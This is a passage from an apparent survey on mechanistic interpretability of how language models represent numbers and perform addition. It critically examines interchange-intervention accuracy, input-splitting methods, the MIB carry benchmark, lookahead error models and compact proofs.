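Most language models seem to represent numbers with similar periods, but this is weaker evidence for a shared addition procedure than it first appears. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for periods in the vectors that models assign to number tokens. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including non-transformer models and word embeddings that predate large language models. The same peaks appeared when they counted how often each number occurs in text, without using a model.

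A peak therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use the remainder, as Fu and colleagues prove. A peak at period 10 means that the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on differ from one another. For a linear classifier to read off the last digit, the vectors for numbers with the same last digit must also be close together compared with the distances between groups. If they are widely scattered, the classifier can do no better than chance, however high the peak is.

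Their experiments with models of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same text, included such a case. A linear classifier for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, although the LSTM had the larger peak. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping how often each number appeared, a transformer kept its peaks but the classifier fell to chance. So a frequency plot alone is poor evidence that a model uses circles, and the patching and ablation results are the main evidence.

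Usable remainders are still common. Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect classifiers for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates from the usual wave-like pattern.

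The periods come partly from the way we write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition in different bases. The models learned usable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but none in base 16. The results also depended on the length of the numbers. With numbers of up to nine digits, which take several tokens, the models reliably learned the base-10 remainders, because each token of the answer is itself a sum modulo 1,000 (plus any carry). With sums up to 999, which take one token, the representations varied with the training method and the random seed, and classifiers for the remainders stayed near chance. Models can therefore learn short sums like those discussed here without these circles, and a pretrained model probably has the circles because of the other text it learned from.

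## What can be done when a summary holds for only some inputs?

When a summary predicts some swaps and not others, researchers can look for the inputs on which it works and describe the rest differently. An average IIA doesn't show whether this will succeed. If the average is 70%, the summary might be exactly right for 84% of inputs and fail on every swap that involves any other input (0.84² is about 0.70). The failures might instead be spread randomly across all kinds of input. The summary might also be wrong throughout, since a network that adds by the magnitude-and-last-digit rule would still match the schoolbook-digits summary on at least 70% of last-digit swaps. The two give the same answer whenever the last digits of the sums differ by less than 5.

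Looking at individual pairs of inputs helps to separate these cases. Suppose an experimenter tries every swap among 1,000 inputs, in both directions. If each swap fails independently with 30% probability, the largest group of inputs in which every swap works will have only about 15 members. If the summary is exactly right for 84% of inputs, that group will have about 840.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tried an early version of this in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They trained BERT on the word-entailment task described earlier. Their summary finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". They ran about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples, and searched for groups in which every swap matched the summary. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the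 swaps had affected the answer at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would have been below $10^{-8}$. Many swaps within each group also changed the answer, so the matches didn't come from swaps that had no effect. But the four groups contain at most 245 of more than 2,600 examples, because one failed swap is enough to keep an example out of a group.

### Assigning inputs to different summaries

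Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, relaxed this requirement and used several summaries at once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to answer prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", with numbers from 1 to 10, and the model learned to answer all 1,000 such prompts correctly.

At a given layer, the model might still hold the three numbers separately, have added two of them, or have finished the sum. Pîslar and colleagues wrote a candidate summary for each possibility, each with one intermediate variable. The table shows what each candidate predicts when the base is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 and the source is 1 + 9 + 6 = 16.

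| Intermediate variable | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| X | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 |
| Y | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| X + Y | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Y + Z | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| X + Z | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 |

The candidate in the last row is the trivial model. It predicts only that copying everything the answer depends on will produce the source's answer. This is true of any network that solves the task, so the trivial model is always faithful but gives no information about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to look for each variable in a subspace of up to 256 dimensions, spanning the states at all the prompt's tokens. The trivial model had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including early layers where the three numbers were still separate.

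Up to layer 4, the candidate models X, Y and Z each had a high IIA. At layer 11, only the trivial model still fitted. In between, all the other candidates were partly right. X + Y did better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y but can't yet use Z. Pîslar and colleagues inferred that in these middle layers the network has reached different stages of the sum for different inputs.

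A combined summary expresses this idea by assigning each input to one candidate. For example, it could state that the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and does something unspecified when X is larger. To find an assignment from data, Pîslar and colleagues used a greedy procedure:

1. For each candidate, they ran the swaps between every pair of inputs and recorded the results in an evaluation graph. Its nodes are the inputs. The edge between two inputs has weight 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither.
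2. They chose a minimum IIA, such as 95%. For each candidate, they went through the inputs from the best connected to the worst and built up a group, keeping its average edge weight at or above the minimum.
3. They assigned the largest group to its candidate, removed those inputs and repeated the search on the rest.
4. They gave the remaining inputs to the trivial model.

Coverage, called "strength" in the paper, is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. It trades off against IIA. If the minimum IIA is low, a single candidate can be assigned every input but will often be wrong, while at a minimum of 100%, a candidate can be assigned only inputs whose swaps with one another all succeed.

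Pîslar and colleagues applied the procedure to layer 7. When they required an IIA of at least 90%, combinations of candidates covered more inputs than any single candidate did, but this advantage disappeared at 80%.

A repeat of the experiment used Boolean expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)". The fine-tuned model again got all 64 of them right. The candidates included the value of X, whether "not" stands in front of X, and the value of "X" or "not X", whichever appears in the expression, denoted $X'$.

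$X'$ is the value of X after applying any "not" in front of it. Another candidate, $V$, is the value of $X'$ after also applying any "not" in front of the whole expression. When the required IIA at layer 10 was 100%, single candidates covered at most half of the inputs. Combining $X'$ with either of the first two candidates raised coverage to 75%, and combining $V$ with the "not" in front of X raised it to 88%.

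These figures look less impressive next to what an empty patch, one that changes nothing, could achieve. Among the 32 inputs for which $X'$ is true, any swap of $X'$ replaces "true" with "true", so the summary predicts no change and the empty patch scores 100%. Of the remaining 32 inputs, 16 have no "not" in front of X, and swapping that variable among them should change nothing either. Together these groups cover 48 of 64 inputs, or 75%. An empty patch can't exceed 75% with any of the combinations above, so only the 88% is clearly better. DAS also trained on 4,096 examples, as many as there are ordered pairs of the 64 inputs, so it had probably seen most of the pairs in the graph. Addition is a better test, because an empty patch could perfectly cover only 10% of the inputs with any one candidate.

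### Sorting inputs into buckets

Pîslar and colleagues' procedure lists inputs for each candidate but gives no rule for recognising them. Li, Tan and colleagues added such a rule in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026). They start with a single imperfect summary and try to find out what distinguishes the inputs on which it works.

They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap can't be due to an ordinary mistake. They then build an interchangeability graph, which joins two inputs only if the swaps in both directions give the predicted answer for every variable of the summary. They search this graph for a quasi-clique, a group in which at least 98% of possible pairs are joined. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely joined. The largest group becomes a bucket. They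 can then search the remaining inputs for more buckets, and the inputs left over form a last bucket of failures.

Finally, they train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket from either human-labelled properties or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents an activation as a small number of active features.

In their first test, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate the logic formula $(A \wedge B) \vee C$ on six symbols. $A$ and $B$ each state that two particular symbols differ, and $C$ states that two others are the same. The model got 99.7% of test cases right. They started from a summary whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a near-perfect location for the answer at the end of the prompt and an earlier one with an IIA of about 78%.

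Bucketing the inputs explained the 78% IIA. $A \wedge B$ was always false in one bucket and always true in the other. Swaps usually worked within a bucket and usually failed between buckets. When $A \wedge B$ is false, the answer is the same as $C$, so a location that holds only $C$ behaves as if it held the answer. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each true half the time, swaps at such a location fail when the source's $C$ is false (probability 1/2) and base and source differ in $A \wedge B$ (probability 3/8). This gives an IIA of 81%, which is close to the measured 78% and supports this reading.

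Li and colleagues then treated $A \wedge B$ as its own variable and repeated the procedure on an early, imperfect location for it. This time $A$ was false throughout the main bucket, which suggested that $A$ was a separate component. After two passes they had the whole formula. They conclude that the network doesn't use the logically equivalent formula $(A \vee C) \wedge (B \vee C)$.

They describe this as recovering the summary from scratch, which is somewhat generous, since they designed the task and already had $A$, $B$ and $C$ as labels for the buckets. On an unfamiliar task, someone would have to think of the right labels. Some of the high scores are also uninformative. When $A \wedge B$ is true, the answer is always yes, so no swap within that bucket should change it. The boundary between the buckets is better evidence, because an empty patch would have separated the inputs by their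 answers instead.

The same problem is much worse in Li and colleagues' test on factual recall. They looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language of a city, using prompts such as "People in Paris speak". They trained it with a version of DAS designed to change the language without changing the city's other attributes, such as its continent or time zone. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were joined in the graph. But English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities each formed a bucket with an IIA of about 98%, while the other cities fell into one with a very low IIA. A classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy.

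Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general. Even this may be too favourable, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, and a patch that never changed the language would score 100% in that bucket. Such a patch would also produce the same buckets overall, and same-language pairs could account for much of the 14.3% too. The classifier shows that the network's activations distinguish English-speaking cities from others, but not that the subspace controls the language in the answer. The summary's useful coverage here is probably close to zero.

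### Mixing mechanisms instead of splitting inputs

Li and colleagues' remaining test gave a more convincing split. It concerns entity retrieval, in which a prompt lists several facts (such as "John fills a cup with beer") and then asks about one of them. Their summary has one variable, the position of that fact in the list. The network is supposed to work out this position and then look up the entry there.

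One test of this approach used Gemma-2-2B with lists of ten facts and replaced the whole state at the last token in layer 15. Only 24% of pairs were joined. The good bucket contained mostly questions about the first three facts and the last one, and the summary failed in the middle of the list. A classifier that used only the position learned exactly this rule, and the inputs it selected had an IIA of 90%. One that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. These scores are meaningful because the position varies within the bucket. If the four positions are equally common, an empty patch would match the prediction on only about a quarter of pairs. But four positions out of ten would cover only about 40% of inputs.

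Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found the failure in the middle of the list by hand, and in *Mixing Mechanisms* they proposed a summary that covers the whole list. They argue that models combine three ways of finding an entry, and they designed swaps in which each way would produce a different answer. In one example, the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. The experimenter copies the last token's state from the source prompt to the base prompt, just before the network retrieves the answer.

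| Mechanism | What the copied state holds | Patched answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second entry" | jam |
| Lexical | "The entry with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None | Nothing relevant | tea |

Some questions require the reflexive mechanism, though it seems roundabout. In these models, the state at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The network can instead answer "Who loves tea?" by storing a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and following it.

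The output "pie" could also mean that the copied state already held the finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source with a word that wasn't in the base, such as "cod". The patched network didn't output "cod", although it did when they patched one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the state holds a pointer that works only if its target is in the prompt.

They found the same pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 entries, the positional mechanism dominates at both ends but accounts for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there are entries close to the predicted position, as if the network knew the position only roughly. Their summary therefore gives entry $i$ the score

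$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R],$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The other two terms each raise a single entry, by a weight that depends on where it is in the list. This resembles the magnitude-and-last-digit rule, in which a broad preference for answers near the estimate combines with a sharp preference for certain answers. For a list of 20 entries, the formula has 44 fitted numbers, so it is short compared with the network but longer than its three terms suggest.

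For each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps in Gemma-2-2B and averaged the network's probabilities. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing. They measured agreement as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows averages over questions about the first, middle and last item of an entry.

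| Summary | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Bell curve for the position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every entry | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The exact-position summary, previously the prevailing view, does worse than treating all entries as equally likely, because it often assigns high probability to the wrong entry. Of the other two mechanisms, the reflexive term matters more for questions about the first item of an entry. Leaving it out lowers the score to 0.69, while leaving out the lexical term hardly lowers it (0.94). For questions about the last item, the lexical term matters more. The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B as well.

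The agreement of 0.95 measures how well the formula predicts the average result of 150 swaps. It is not an IIA of 95%, and the formula could still be wrong about many individual swaps. The comparison also covers only the listed entries, and the test combinations lie between combinations used for fitting, so the test doesn't require much generalisation. The formula adds the three terms, although the researchers saw the mechanisms strengthen and weaken one another when the mechanisms pointed to nearby entries. When the researchers inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler text between the entries, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more diffuse, so weights fitted on short prompts would probably be wrong for long ones.

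Even so, a mixture seems better suited to heuristic ensembles than a split. A split assigns each input to one procedure, but in Llama3-8B several types of heuristic contribute to solving every arithmetic problem. A mixture can represent these combined contributions, and it covers every input.

### How a split can mislead

Splitting the inputs into groups can make a false summary look perfect. The schoolbook-digits summary is wrong about the network from the start of this section, which adds by the magnitude-and-last-digit rule. But if sums ending in 0 to 4 form one group and sums ending in 5 to 9 form another, the last digits within each group are always less than 5 apart, so the false summary predicts every swap within a group correctly. Its IIA and coverage are both 100%.

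Only swaps between the groups expose the mistake. The two summaries disagree on 40% of these swaps, and the rule has a tie on another 20%. Pîslar and colleagues' procedure checks only swaps within a group, so it would ignore 90% of all pairs if there were ten groups of equal size. Li and colleagues handle this better because they treat failures between buckets as a sign that the summary lacks a variable.

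If researchers choose a group of inputs because its swaps succeeded, the group will score high on those swaps whether or not it reflects anything real. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic when researchers scan many candidates and report the best one. The simplest correction divides the allowed error probability by the number of candidates. This is practical for a dozen summaries but not for groups of inputs, since the 512 prompts in Li and colleagues' entity test have $2^{512}$ possible groups.

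A more practical approach is to fix the membership rule first and then run swaps on new inputs, as Li and colleagues do with their classifiers. This answers only part of the objection, because their new inputs still come from the same template, with ten facts in each list. The rule "positions 1, 2, 3 and 10" would probably fail on a list of 20, although "near the start or at the very end" might work. The autoencoder classifier is more accurate than the position rule, but it is harder to learn from, because its predictions of when the summary will work come without a reason that a person can easily check.

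Restricting the inputs also changes the claim. A score can depend heavily on the choice of swaps. In an example from Asiaee, a compressed version of a small image classifier matched the original on 98% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 56% when the chance was 50%. A report of 98% IIA within a bucket therefore needs to include the overall IIA and the coverage. Better statistics would make these numbers more reliable, but as Asiaee acknowledges, they can't establish that the summary captures the right causal structure.

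Finally, coverage doesn't measure how complicated the split is. In the Boolean task, suppose a split with 75% coverage puts 32 inputs in one group, 16 in another and 16 in the remainder. If the split follows no rule, listing it takes about 90 bits. Listing the network's answers to all 64 inputs takes only 64 bits, so a plain table of answers would be shorter than the split alone. If every input has its own group, coverage is complete and no swap can fail, because no group has a second input to swap with. The summary is then a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues showed a similar problem with alignments, where almost any summary fits if the map is unrestricted.

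Researchers can restrict splits of the inputs to conditions that fit in a sentence and that they choose before running the swaps, just as they restrict alignments to linear maps. For addition, obvious conditions include whether the units digits produce a carry and how large the sum is. Swapping the neurons for one digit often failed in Llama3-8B. Sorting such swaps by these conditions would show whether the digit summary works reliably for some sums or fails about equally on all of them.

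## How much predictive accuracy does a summary lose?

The loss depends on which predictions one counts, and a good score on one measure is easily mistaken for a good score on another. For example, if an ordinary calculator is used to summarize a network that gets 95% of additions right, it will match the network's answers on that 95% but predict none of its errors.

| Measure | What it compares | The calculator's score |
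|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The summary's answers with the true sums | 100% |
| Output agreement | The summary's answers with the network's, on ordinary inputs | 95% |
| Agreement under intervention (IIA) | The two answers after the same swap | None, because a calculator names no intermediate variables to swap |
| Error prediction | The two answers on inputs that the network gets wrong | 0% |

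The calculator reaches 95% output agreement without explaining anything about the network, because it adds correctly and the network is right 95% of the time. A summary that matches all of the network's right answers and a share $e$ of its wrong ones has an output agreement of $0.95 + 0.05e$, so explaining half of the errors raises the score only from 95% to 97.5%. Output agreement therefore means little without the network's own accuracy for comparison, just as IIA means little without the score of an empty patch.

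A true summary can match the network's answers less often than the calculator does. Suppose the network adds by combining a noisy estimate with a last digit. It is right on 95% of problems, so the calculator matches it on 95%, and its errors are equally often 10 too high and 10 too low. A summary that follows the same rule but draws its own random noise will mostly make its errors on different problems. Both are right on 0.95² of problems, or 90.25%, and they give the same wrong answer on about 0.1%, so they agree on only 90.4%. A noisy summary should therefore give a probability for each answer, and the experimenter should score those probabilities. The calculator does badly on that test because it gives every wrong answer a probability of zero.

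Some figures from earlier sections don't fit any of the four measures. The circuit faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama3-8B and the fall from 95% to 86% when Feucht and colleagues kept only 28 neurons in one block both come from comparing a network with a reduced copy of itself, not from testing a summary's predictions.

### The carry in a public benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reports the best-known intervention scores for a summary of addition. It scores how well different methods locate the carry from the schoolbook summary of two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, using prompts such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". It tests each method on the residual stream at every layer, at the end of the second number and at the end of the prompt, and counts the better of the two positions. DAS learns a 16-dimensional subspace. Other methods select neurons, principal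 components (the directions in which activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder features to copy.

Researchers have since tried to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team added a non-linear function to DAS. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis published results for random subspaces, as a control, and for their own method, which takes its training targets from the model's outputs. The table gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

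| What the experimenter copies | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 26% (26%) | 26% (26%) |
| The whole state | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |
| Selected neurons | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| The DAS subspace | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| The non-linear variant of DAS | no entry | 53% (65%) |
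| Muratore and Mathis's subspace | 38% (46%) | 52% (64%) |

These numbers depend on which pairs were tested. Half of the pairs are random. In the other half, the carry-only pairs, the source has the same tens digits as the base but the opposite carry, as with 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. An empty patch matches the summary on about 50.5% of random pairs, as calculated earlier, and on none of the carry-only pairs. That averages to 25%, almost exactly what the random subspaces scored.

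A patch that copies the source's whole answer would also score about 50% on average. It would succeed on carry-only pairs like the example, where the summary predicts that removing the carry from 17 + 75 gives 82, which is the source's own answer. It would fail on nearly all random pairs. Llama's 65% is not far above this average, and every score for Gemma is below it. The breakdown by type of pair also suggests copying. In Llama, the DAS subspace, which probably held the answer's tens digit, did well on carry-only pairs, but the benchmark's team describes the result on random pairs as "a total failure".

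Weak search methods don't seem to explain the low scores, since DAS located the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions with an IIA of 91% in Llama and 93% in Gemma at the best layer. The benchmark's team suggested that the models might have no carry variable or might represent it non-linearly. Results from the competition slightly weaken the non-linear explanation, because the same non-linear variant that raised Llama's average scores by 9 to 12 points for facts about cities did not improve scores for the carry. Still, only one team has tried this, and Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' result on flexible maps as a reason for caution.

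Muratore and Mathis also trained an edit to make Gemma-2 2B give whichever of two sums they requested, one with the carry and one without. The edit worked 63.7% of the time. Swapping in the carry subspace from a real problem worked 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. So they could steer the answer somewhat in either direction, but they had not found a place where the model stores the carry. They also note that versions of the benchmark paper report different addition scores and that the benchmark's public leaderboard has no arithmetic entry, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

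High scores need checking too. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that subspaces trained with DAS often change the output more than copying the whole state, which includes the subspace. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the sentiment of film reviews, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. This can happen when the rest of the state counteracts the change, and the usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the input's actual effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. IIA can miss this excess because it only records which answer scores highest. For the carry, their comparison makes sense only on pairs where the summary predicts the source's own answer, since copying the whole state should fail on most other pairs.

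### Errors are the harder test

The benchmark excludes every problem that the model gets wrong, so it can't show whether the carry summary explains any mistakes. This removes few problems for Llama, which gets 96% of the additions right, but about a third of them for Gemma, which gets only 65% right.

Researchers can include a model's errors when they fit and test a summary. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace of Gemma-2 2B on school science questions, using the model's own answers as targets, whether right or wrong. They then copied this subspace from 111 questions that the model gets wrong into other questions. The patched model chose the same wrong option 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The subspace trained on correct answers did slightly better on the benchmark's own score (71.5% against 70.0%), but that score rewards correct answers,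 so it can favour a subspace that tracks the model less well.

The most direct work on addition errors concerns models that write a sum one digit at a time, from left to right. Such a model must choose the first digit of 147 + 255 before writing the others, but whether that digit is 3 or 4 depends on a carry that starts in the units column. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that models look only one column ahead. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds column receives a carry whatever the units digits are. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and under the proposed rule the model guesses with equal chances.

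The rule was tested on Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models with 100 problems of each kind. The table shows how often the first digit was right.

| Kind of problem | Example | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
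| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 80% | 75% |

Nearly all the errors occur where the rule predicts, which is impressive for a rule with no fitted numbers. But the models do better on the hard problems than the rule allows. A model that used only the hundreds and tens digits couldn't tell the last two kinds of problem apart, so its accuracies on them would add up to 100%, however often it guessed "carry". The actual totals are 148% for Mistral, 174% for the larger Gemma and 143% for the smaller one, so all three models must be using some information from the units column. Linear probes, trained on the model's state as it writes the first digit, recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, but even a rough estimate of the size of the units would help with the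 carry.

Baeumel and colleagues also overestimate the rule's overall accuracy. They predict 97.4% for the first digit of a sum of two numbers because they treat all 19 possible totals of the tens digits as equally likely. But 9 is the most common total, and one in ten pairs of random digits adds up to it, so the rule should be right 95% of the time. A model that ignored the units digits could reach at most 95.5%, by always guessing the likelier "no carry". Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral got 94.0%, the smaller Gemma 92.2% and the larger one 98.8%. The rule is therefore a fair summary of Mistral and the smaller Gemma, but it isn't the upper limit that Baeumel and colleagues take it to be, since the larger Gemma exceeds it.

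### Sums of more than two numbers

When a model adds more numbers, carries can be larger, so looking one column ahead leaves more cases in doubt. With $k$ numbers, the units column can pass on a carry of up to $c = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$. The carry into the hundreds is then uncertain whenever the total of the tens digits ends in $10 - c$ or more. With random digits, all endings are equally likely, so the rule is right with probability

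$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{c}{10} = 1 - \frac{c}{20}.$$

| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% |

The correction is small. Baeumel and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on the first digit followed the published curve closely. With eight or more numbers the models did worse, perhaps because they had seen few such sums in training. A model with a noisy running total would also get worse as it adds more numbers, so the decline in accuracy is weak evidence for the rule, and the close match between the level of accuracy and the curve is better evidence.

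Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit sum as one token, so it doesn't need to look ahead, and it got 99 to 100% on all five kinds of problem. With six-digit numbers it has to write two tokens, and the last digit of the first token can depend on a carry from the second. That digit was much less accurate when the carry had to pass through an intermediate column. Llama-3-70B got the same digit right in 79% of problems without a carry, 67% with a direct carry and 48% with a carry from further away. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the 70B model uses the same rule. The fall to 48% fits, but under the rule the first two figures should be equal and close to 100%. With 100 problems of each kind, chance could explain part of the 12-point gap, but not the 21% error rate on problems without a carry.

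They also tested the rule with an intervention in Gemma-2 9B, using the neurons for the tens digit that Baeumel and colleagues had selected in *Modular Arithmetic*. In one pair, the base was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 347 + 482 = 829, which has a carry from the tens. Over 200 such pairs, copying the tens neurons' activations from the source into the base lowered the probability of the base's own first digit (here 5) by 49.6 percentage points and raised that of the next digit (6) by 48.8 points. So the tens neurons influence the hundreds digit as the rule requires. All of these swaps added a carry, and none tested the more doubtful half of the rule, that the units have no influence.

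*AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes errors in much longer sums with a single fitted number. It assumes that a model makes mistakes only at "close carries", columns where it is a close call whether there is a carry, and that it fails at each of them independently with probability $p$. The model then gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15, and a model that fails at 5% of them would get 46% of such sums right. The formula often matches the pattern of errors, though not for every model. Since $p$ is fitted to the observed error rate, the test of the description is whether the errors are spread as independent failures would be, not whether it reproduces that rate.

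### Which wrong answer?

It is easier to predict where a model fails than which wrong answer it gives. Under the magnitude-and-last-digit rule, a noisy estimate makes the answer wrong by exactly 10. The lookahead rule concerns the first digit, so the answer is wrong by 100 if the other digits are right. Baeumel and colleagues give two typical wrong answers.

| Problem | Lookahead error, other digits right | Magnitude error, last digit right | Typical wrong answer |
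|---|---|---|---|
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 301 | 391 or 411 | 391 |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 498 | 388 or 408 | 400 |

They suggest that after writing a wrong first digit, the model chooses the remaining digits to stay close to the true sum. This explains 400, the number starting with a 4 that is nearest to the true sum of 398. It doesn't fully explain 391, since 399 also starts with a 3 and is closer to the true sum of 401. But 391 is the nearest number that starts with a 3 and has the right last digit. The lookahead rule predicts where the first mistake occurs, and the magnitude-and-last-digit rule predicts the rest of the answer in one of the two examples. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

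The two accounts also predict errors in these models on some of the same problems. When the tens digits add up to 9, the sum is always within 10 of a multiple of 100, where a slightly wrong estimate of the magnitude could also change the first digit. Problems such as 147 + 255 and 151 + 251 would distinguish the accounts. Both sums are 402, so a noisy magnitude should make them equally hard, but under the lookahead rule only 147 + 255 is hard, because the tens digits in 151 + 251 already add up to 10. The models made almost no mistakes on problems with a carry from the tens. This slightly favours the lookahead rule, because about a fifth of those sums would also lie just above a multiple of 100 if the digits were random.

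Some errors fit neither account. Wen and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, only errors in which a digit is off by one fit their account of noisy carries. The other errors are scattered over more distant regions in their maps of the model's activations, so even a perfect account of carries would not explain them.

### Compact proofs

Scores on samples can't rule out failures on untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an account of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models did this with 99.9% accuracy. The head copies what it attends to, and it gives more weight to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying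 the weight by about 3.4.

A proof here is a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, together with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
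| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The first simplification makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy bound by less than 5 points, while the next makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the bound by 25 points. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter in models that fitted the simplified account better. One can therefore grade an account by how tight a bound it gives at a fixed proof length.

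Small unexplained errors loosen the bound because the proof has to cover the worst case. In these networks, a product of four matrices determines how much weight each number receives. The strongest pattern in this product is simple and about 620 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of the small errors, the bound became useless. The actual errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but this can't tighten the bound unless the proof includes a reason why they don't.

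The problem would be severe for a heuristic ensemble. Suppose each of 3,200 neurons makes a contribution to a logit that differs by 0.01 from what its label predicts. If the signs are random, the total deviation is typically about $0.01 \times \sqrt{3200} \approx 0.6$, but in the worst case it is 32. If the right answer leads by 5 logits, the deviations would almost never change the model's answer in practice, but the proof could not guarantee that answer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case.

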